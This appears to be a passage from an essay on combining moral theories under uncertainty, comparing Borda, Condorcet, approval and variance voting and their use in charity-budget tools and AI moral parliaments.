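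A more sophisticated Condorcet method would not help, because Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method has the corresponding fault in elections. Under any such method, adding a voter with the same preferences as an existing voter can make the result worse by the preferences they share.

Borda cannot fail in this way because, after the update, each option's total is a weighted average of its old total and its score on the theory that gained credence. If one option was ahead of another on both, it is still ahead on the average.

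An option's Borda score here is the number of options ranked below it, weighted by the credence in each theory. Before the update, the scores in sixteenths are 27 for A, 26 for B, 24 for D and 19 for C. Afterwards, the scores in twentieths are 32 for D, 31 for C, 30 for B and 27 for A. MacAskill and colleagues instead give 30 for D, 29 for B, 28 for C and 27 for A, because a footnote multiplies by 4 for the fifth theory when its credence of 5/20 requires 5. The same working appears in the thesis, where the new credences are in nineteenths, which is probably where the 4 came from. D wins either way, so the error doesn't affect the argument. The corrected order is slightly better for MacAskill, because it puts C above B, as does the theory that gained credence.

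### What singles out Borda

Updating Consistency rules out Condorcet methods, but several other rules satisfy it. My Favourite Theory does, because its verdict can only change to that of the theory that has gained credence. My Favourite Option does too. It is a *scoring rule*, which means it gives points for each position in a ranking and adds them up. First place gets one point and every other position gets none. MacAskill and colleagues report Moulin's finding that, among the plausible and commonly discussed voting systems, only scoring rules satisfy Updating Consistency. They also require that a higher position always earn more points than a lower one, which excludes My Favourite Option but leaves many ways to set the points.

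The worked cases don't narrow the choice much further. Suppose first place out of three earns 1 point, last place earns 0, and second place earns some amount *m* in between. The retrial wins in Judge whenever *m* is more than 1/66, and C wins in Hiring Decision for any such *m*, so Borda's even spacing, which sets *m* at one half, needs a separate argument.

MacAskill bases his choice of the Borda rule on a theorem that H. P. Young published in 1974. Young's condition, *Cancellation*, requires that if an agent thinks, of every pair of options, that each is equally likely to be the better one, then all the options are equally appropriate. Borda is the only scoring rule that satisfies it. For example, someone might have 50 per cent credence in a theory that ranks the options A, B, C and 50 per cent in one that ranks them C, B, A. If first place scores 1, second place *m* and last place 0, then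 A and C each score one half and B scores *m*, so the three tie only if *m* is one half, as it is under Borda.

A cautious person could reject the tie and prefer B, because B is certain not to be the worst option. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference is the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion. They favour risk neutrality when choiceworthiness is cardinal, so they favour it in the ordinal case too.

 

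That reply is hard to accept because risk neutrality has no clear meaning for ordinal theories. A risk-neutral person prefers B to an even chance of A or C only if B is more than halfway from the worse of the two to the better, and an ordinal theory has no halfway point. MacAskill and colleagues use a case with these two rankings to show why cardinal theories need another rule, variance voting. A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory, and 0, 90 and 100 on the other. Under the Borda rule all three tie, although B is close to the best option on both theories.

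### Two ways to flick a switch

Another objection concerns how one counts options. In an example that MacAskill credits to Graham Oddie, Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing (A), flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead (B), or push a large man onto the track to stop it (C). She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the options B, C, A. She has 30 per cent in a simple Kantianism that ranks A first and B and C equal, and 30 per cent in a sophisticated Kantianism that ranks them A, B, C. Flicking the switch wins with 50 points, against 40 for doing nothing and −90 for pushing the man.

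Now suppose that the switch can go left or right, with the same result. Each way of flicking it still scores 50, because every theory ranks the two equally. But doing nothing now ranks above one more option on the Kantian theories and below one more on utilitarianism. It gains 60 points and loses 40, which brings its score to 60, so it wins. Under the Borda rule, a morally trivial fact about the switch has changed what Sophie should do.

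MacAskill thought this objection would be devastating if it had no answer. His answer, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to give each option a size, or *measure*, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's Borda score becomes the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If Sophie's three original options each have size 1/3, flicking the switch scores 16⅔ and doing nothing scores 13⅓. Splitting the switch option into two halves of size 1/6 leaves both scores unchanged. Sizes also let the rule handle infinitely many options, since infinitely many sizes can have a finite sum.

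The difficulty is how to measure these sizes. MacAskill points out that "Tim picks up a cup" seems to cover more possibilities than "Tim picks up a whisky-filled cup at 2am on Christmas Day". He lists several candidate measures, including ones based on the possible positions and velocities of all particles, the length of the shortest description of a world, and the agent's probabilities before she has any evidence. He prefers to rely on an intuitive sense of size rather than choose between them.

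Christian Tarsney replies that there may be no natural measure that keeps irrelevant empirical details from affecting the result. Sophie's case supports him. If doing nothing, flicking the switch and pushing the man have sizes *a*, *b* and *c*, then doing nothing scores 20*b* + 20*c* and flicking the switch scores 70*c* − 20*a*. Since the sizes add up to 1, flicking the switch wins only if *c* is greater than 2/7. The choice between these two options therefore depends on the size of pushing the man, which no theory ranks above flicking the switch. Measures solve the problem of duplicates, but the result still depends on a quantity that seems to have no moral importance. The economist Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, similarly objects that Borda is "highly and implausibly sensitive" to duplicates and inferior options in elections.

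### Losing an applicant

Removing an option can also change the result. In Hiring Decision, Borda selects C, but if applicant A withdraws, it selects B, because Jason has 60 per cent credence that B is better than C. This violates *Contraction Consistency*, the condition that removing unchosen options should not affect which of the others is appropriate.

MacAskill argues that the Borda rule's violation of Contraction Consistency can't be a reason to prefer another voting rule. A version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule based on rankings alone can satisfy Contraction Consistency while also respecting unanimous rankings, working for any set of rankings, and preventing any one voter from dictating the result. Those last three conditions are hard to give up.

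He also doubts that the condition is right for moral theories. If C wins, someone might object that a majority favours B over C. While A is available, Jason can reply that an even larger majority favours A over B, so the objection would count against B as well. Jason can't give this reply once A is unavailable. This explains why removing A might matter, but it relies on treating theories as if they were people with claims against one another.

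MacAskill and colleagues consider two further reasons for accepting the condition. One is that rules that violate it invite tactical voting, but this is no threat when the voters are theories. The other is that an agent whose choices form a cycle could end up with a strictly worse version of what she started with. In reply, they cite Arif Ahmed's argument that such agents can avoid this. Gustafsson's case of shifting credences remains a separate problem for Borda, although the case needs cardinal scores.

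Scoring each option against every conceivable option would restore consistency, because the scores would not change when an applicant withdrew. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this, partly because nobody could work out the scores.

### Tarsney's alternative

Tarsney also objects that Borda treats ordinal theories as if they were cardinal. In Judge, Borda converts the deontological theory's ranking into +2 for acquittal, 0 for a retrial and −2 for conviction, as though a retrial were exactly halfway between freeing an innocent man and convicting him. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023) similarly describes the Borda school as using rank to impute strength of preference.

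MacAskill could reply that the numbers are only a device for reaching a decision and don't describe the theories. He and his colleagues give this reply to a related complaint, that their rules compare theories inconsistently. But even spacing still needs a justification, and the one given is Cancellation, which is open to the doubt described above.

Tarsney would instead use the *uncovered set*, a Condorcet method that relies only on which option wins each pairwise vote. When there are no tied votes, one option *covers* another if it beats that option and every option that option beats. The agent may choose any option that no other option covers. In Judge, the retrial covers both alternatives, so it is the only appropriate option. In Hiring Decision, each applicant beats one rival and loses to the other, so no applicant covers another and Jason may hire any of the three.

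In Sophie's case, doing nothing beats every alternative by 60 to 40, however many ways there are to flick the switch. It is therefore the only uncovered option, so Sophie can choose it without measuring anything.

In Tactical Decisions, the rule also avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods. The uncovered options are A, B and D before the update and A, C and D afterwards, so C, the best option on the theory that gained credence, replaces B. Tarsney claims only that his rule mostly avoids the objection.

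However, the uncovered set often leaves the choice open. It excludes only one of Jane's four options and none of Jason's, even though the symmetry of his case seems to favour C. Anyone who shares MacAskill's confidence about that case has a reason to keep the Borda rule, while those who think a cycle of majorities alone can't settle anything will prefer Tarsney's answer.

### Theories that don't rank everything

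Few people have credence only in ordinal theories, and Borda's main advantage is less secure when an agent also has credence in cardinal ones. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a procedure that first averages the comparable cardinal theories and then uses Borda to combine the result with the ordinal theories. Suppose an agent has credence 4/9 in an ordinal theory that ranks the options A, B, C. She also has credence in two comparable cardinal theories. One, with credence 2/9, gives A, B and C scores of 20, 10 and 0, and the other, with credence 3/9, gives them 0, 10 and 20. The average of the cardinal theories ranks C first and has 5/9 of the weight, so C wins. If the agent then loses all credence in the first cardinal theory, the ordinal theory's share rises to 4/7 and A wins. Giving up a theory that ranks A first has made A win, which violates Updating Consistency. MacAskill and colleagues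 regard this as a serious problem, and they credit Tarsney with a case in which a single-step procedure also fails.

Other theories don't provide a complete ranking. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, mentions an extreme libertarian view that only sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, and theories on which some options are incomparable. The Borda rule has no good way to score incomparable options. An option that is neither above nor below any other scores 0, the same as an option in the exact middle of a full ranking.

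Lee Elkin argues that a version of Borda extended to handle incomplete rankings fails, and recommends approval voting instead. Each theory approves some of the options, and the agent chooses the option whose approving theories have the highest total credence. This is simpler than Borda and doesn't require a theory to compare every pair of options. Tarsney finds it plausible that every moral theory must at least separate permissible options from impermissible ones. If so, every theory can cast an approval ballot.

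However, the result depends on how many options each theory approves, which a ranking alone doesn't determine. If each theory approves only the options it ranks first, approval voting is the same as My Favourite Option, and Julia should convict an innocent man. If each theory approves its top two, the retrial wins with 100 per cent, against 65 for acquittal and 35 for conviction.

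## What do these rules recommend for charity budgets and AI systems?

People who apply these rules to charity budgets or AI systems usually begin by scoring every option under every theory, and the Borda rule would discard most of that information. For cardinal theories that lack a common unit, MacAskill recommends *variance voting* instead. It rescales the scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean), then averages them for each option, weighting each theory by the credence it is given.

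Take the earlier case of two equally likely theories that score A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and at 0, 90 and 100, where the Borda rule gives a three-way tie. A plain average picks C, with 50 points to 49.5 for B, but only because the second theory's numbers happen to be ten times as large. Variance voting subtracts each theory's mean from its scores and divides the results by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

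| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

B now wins easily.

### Why equalise the variance?

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend the rule with a principle of *equal say*, on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the agent does. A theory that scores all options the same has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. With two options, each theory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two scores, and the uniform theories lie along the diagonal. A theory that scores the options −4 and 1 is five times as far from the diagonal as one that scores them 3 and 4. For any number of options, this distance is proportional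 to the standard deviation of the scores, so the principle requires theories with equal credence to have equal variance.

The argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Under another measure, equal say requires every theory to have the same gap between its best and worst options, a rule that Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject Lockhart's rule because of cases like this one. A woman is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarian theory whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth. This would hold even if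 her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

The absolutist theory has this power because it places almost every option at one end of its scale or the other, while the utilitarian theory places most options close together and only a few near the extremes. Variance depends on all the options, so equalising it across the two theories shrinks the absolutist scale relative to the utilitarian one.

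That remedy requires the variance across all the decisions the woman might face. If she rescaled each decision separately, a choice about lying could not have higher stakes on one theory than on the other. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that rescaling this way can also make an agent's choices form a cycle. They admit that an agent will often have very little idea where an option falls in the wider distribution. They disagree with each other about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

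### A parliament of effective altruists

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built its Moral Parliament Tool so that donors could apply different rules to the same moral views. The tool describes a worldview by how much importance, from 0 to 1, it gives to different beneficiaries, present and future people, creating good as opposed to preventing harm, different kinds of value such as pleasure or justice, and risk. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, gives weight to justice but not pleasure, and is strongly averse to risk. Each project has a profile that records who benefits and how, how large the effects would be if it succeeded, and how likely it is to fail or backfire. The tool calculates a project's score on a worldview by combining their profiles.

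The team then modelled the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In a 2019 survey of the movement, 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12 per cent with other forms of consequentialism, 8 per cent with virtue ethics and 3.5 per cent with deontology. The team gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarian worldviews. A quarter of those seats went to negative utilitarians, who value preventing suffering but not creating pleasure. The parliament considered nine hypothetical projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

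| Rule | Recommended funding |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Large projects on catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | A wide spread |
| Nash bargaining | A wide spread, much like the marketplace |

Some of these differences follow directly from the rules. In the tool's version of ranked-choice voting, delegates vote on projects, not on ways of dividing the money, so one project always gets everything. In the moral marketplace, each worldview spends a share of the budget proportional to its seats, so worldviews with different favourites spread the money. The team assumed that each project does less good per dollar as it grows, which also encourages spreading, but found the same general pattern without this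 assumption.

The results also depended on the estimated size of a project's effects. One hypothetical project, the Cassandra Fund, campaigns for safety laws by raising awareness of existential threats. With seats divided equally between all the worldviews, it did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the team multiplied the fund's estimated effects by ten, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not. Nash bargaining is unaffected by a change in a theory's units, but raising the estimate for one project changes how it compares with the others.

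Rethink Priorities warns that its projects are not accurate portraits of real charities. Its researchers spent many hours discussing the numbers and found it hard to agree. They chose the default sizes partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order. The gaps between projects are therefore less certain than their order, and MEC depends on those gaps. The researchers also acknowledge that deontologists may care more about which acts are permissible than about how much value those acts produce, and might behave differently in a parliament. If MacAskill and colleagues are right that Kant's ethics only ranks acts, the tool assigns its Kantian worldview numbers that the theory doesn't supply.

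Later versions of the tool cover narrower questions. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* gives equal seats to six worldviews, including a libertarian one and one that prioritizes people in immediate danger. For infectious disease, MEC gave slightly more than half the money to vaccine projects. Maximin, which makes the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible, gave more to antiviral drugs. When the parliament had to choose a single project, the Borda rule and ranked-choice voting both picked vaccine outreach. This version assumes that all projects have effects of about the same size.

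In another version, Rethink Priorities used estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell to compare three health programmes with Heifer International, which gives farm animals and training to poor families. With GiveWell's moral weights alone, MEC gave Heifer about 18 per cent of the money. Adding an equal number of delegates who count harm to farmed animals reduced that share, and maximin reduced it further.

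The published scores also show how much can depend on the choice of unit. Two of the worldviews disagree about Heifer and MiracleFeet, a charity that treats children's club feet:

| | Income-focused worldview | Farmed-animal worldview |
|---|---|---|
| Heifer International | 8,183 | 366 |
| MiracleFeet | 3,633 | 1,169 |

Suppose a donor has credence only in these two worldviews and will give everything to one charity. Under MEC, she should choose Heifer if her credence in the income-focused view is above 15 per cent. These scores assume that both views value a child's life equally and that the income-focused view values extra income ten times as much as the other view does. One could just as well assume that they value income equally and that the income-focused view values life and health a tenth as much. That divides all the income-focused view's scores by ten and raises the threshold to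 64 per cent. Variance voting over the four charities puts the threshold at 57 per cent on either assumption.

### Trolley problems for learning agents

Early work on AI ran into similar problems with units and stakes. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) studied agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. MEC would give more influence to any theory whose designer happened to use larger numbers, so they tested two voting methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem.

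In the method they call *Nash voting*, each theory has a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions over a series of steps. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted vote. Each theory learns to spend its budget in competition with the others. (The name refers to Nash's idea of equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and not to his bargaining solution.)

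The theory with more credence always won when the agent faced a single decision about whether to divert a trolley, however many lives were at stake, because there was no later decision to save votes for. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and did not know how many people the second would threaten, the theories saved some votes for it, so the result depended somewhat on the stakes.

Nash voting also missed compromises. In another test, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. Utilitarianism favoured pushing the man and deontology favoured doing nothing. Diverting the trolley was a reasonable compromise, but Nash voting almost never chose it, though it occasionally did after the theories had been trained against unidentified opponents. Variance voting, which rules out tactical voting, chose the compromise whenever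 the credences were fairly close.

However, variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that was terrible on both theories. The agent never chose it, but its presence made the agent less likely to divert the trolley. A simplified calculation for a single decision shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that diverting the trolley kills one person and doing nothing kills five:

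| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

Diverting the trolley wins if credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent, but adding the doomsday option raises that threshold to 89 per cent. The option stretches the utilitarian scale much more than the deontological one, so the difference between one death and five becomes tiny after rescaling. Designers could delete an option that is worst on every theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend that fix to harder cases. The option did not affect Nash voting in this test.

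### Language models as delegates

Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* suggests that AI systems could simulate a moral parliament of important moral views or stakeholders. It argues that, compared with fixed values, a parliament could adapt as values change, favour compromise over fanaticism and make the system's reasoning easier to inspect.

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes a detailed design in which language models representing deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics each draft an answer to a moral question, then revise one another's drafts. Each model scores the final versions from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Despite the name, this last step maximizes expected choiceworthiness (MEC) and assumes that the models' scores share a common scale.

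They tested only the scoring, not whether the delegates would reach good compromises. Three chatbots saw 40 examples and then scored 20 answers separately for each theory. Their errors were 35 to 72 per cent smaller than when they gave one score for all three theories without examples. But some of this improvement was guaranteed, because a single score cannot match three different targets.

In a later experiment, delegates did debate and vote. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, had OpenAI's o3 model play six characters, each with one vote, who had to choose a policy for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Some represented moral theories, and others represented people with a stake in the decision, such as an intensive care nurse. Zohny ran the debate twice, replacing a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal adviser the second time. Both panels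 voted four to two for a policy that ranks patients by prognosis, breaks ties by a weighted lottery, and never takes a ventilator from one patient to give to another.

Despite the agreement, three of the four characters who took part in both debates changed their votes. The consequentialist first supported reallocating ventilators, arguing that it would save six to nine more people. In the second debate it gave more weight to lost public trust, lawsuits and trauma among staff, and voted against reallocation. Delegates in a moral parliament may trade votes, but their theory's assessment of the options should change only if the facts do. Since Zohny ran each panel once, some of the shift may be random variation in the model's answers.

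Other experiments suggest that the format of a discussion can change its result. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in at most 3 per cent of cases, while the other two changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 usually followed the model that had spoken first. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time when Claude began, but only 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 did. The models were not representing moral theories, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, in a parliament of such models, a theory's influence could depend on its place in the speaking order as well as its credence.

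In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) compared how six models judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups, and found that the groups were more utilitarian. If the same happened among delegates, discussion would give utilitarianism more influence than its share of the seats.

### Credences or population shares?

All these procedures except one-member-one-vote panels need weights for the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing the weights on either the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected. A survey measures how many people hold a theory, not how probable anyone thinks it is.

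Counting the theories people identify with most and averaging their credences can produce different seat shares, even when everyone agrees. Suppose that each of 100 people has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in deontology. A survey of which view they identify with most, like the effective altruism survey, would give utilitarianism every seat, while averaging their credences would give it 60 per cent.

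An individual weights theories by credence because she might be wrong, and a theory's popularity is at best indirect evidence that it is true. A public system that weights theories by the share of people who hold them needs a democratic justification instead, namely that the people it affects should have a say in how it behaves. Sepielli's objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory is weaker here, because ignoring a view that 30 per cent of people hold may be unfair to those people. Tactical voting also becomes a problem again, since people can misreport their views to change the result.

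Even with good data on public opinion, someone has to turn the data into moral theories. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) tests Borda voting on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The rule worked well on average, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers formulated the moral principles. The study recommends caution, partly because good credences are still hard to form.

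One way to avoid numerical weights is to rank the theories by priority, as *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) does. A lower theory then matters only when the higher ones don't settle the choice, which gives the top theory much the same control as My Favourite Theory would. Theories with equal priority still need some other procedure.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, start from population shares but adjust them to the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either a patient or a stock of insulin that many others may need. Utilitarianism starts with a weight of 60 per cent and deontology with 40. The robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so they multiply utilitarianism's weight by 0.1 for assessing the insulin, which reduces it to 13 per cent after rescaling. Utilitarianism keeps its 60 per cent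 weight for assessing the patient.

Using different weights for different options can overrule a unanimous verdict. Szabo and Modgil show this with two forms of utilitarianism that both favour saving the insulin:

| | Score for insulin | Weight | Score for patient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

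The robot saves the patient, although both theories rank the insulin higher. Szabo and Modgil argue that this isn't necessarily a flaw and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But the robot's reversal depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores leaves the theory unchanged, yet the insulin then wins by 1 to 0. It would be more natural to account for the robot's poor predictions by lowering the insulin's expected value on each theory that depends on them, while keeping the theories' weights the same for every option.
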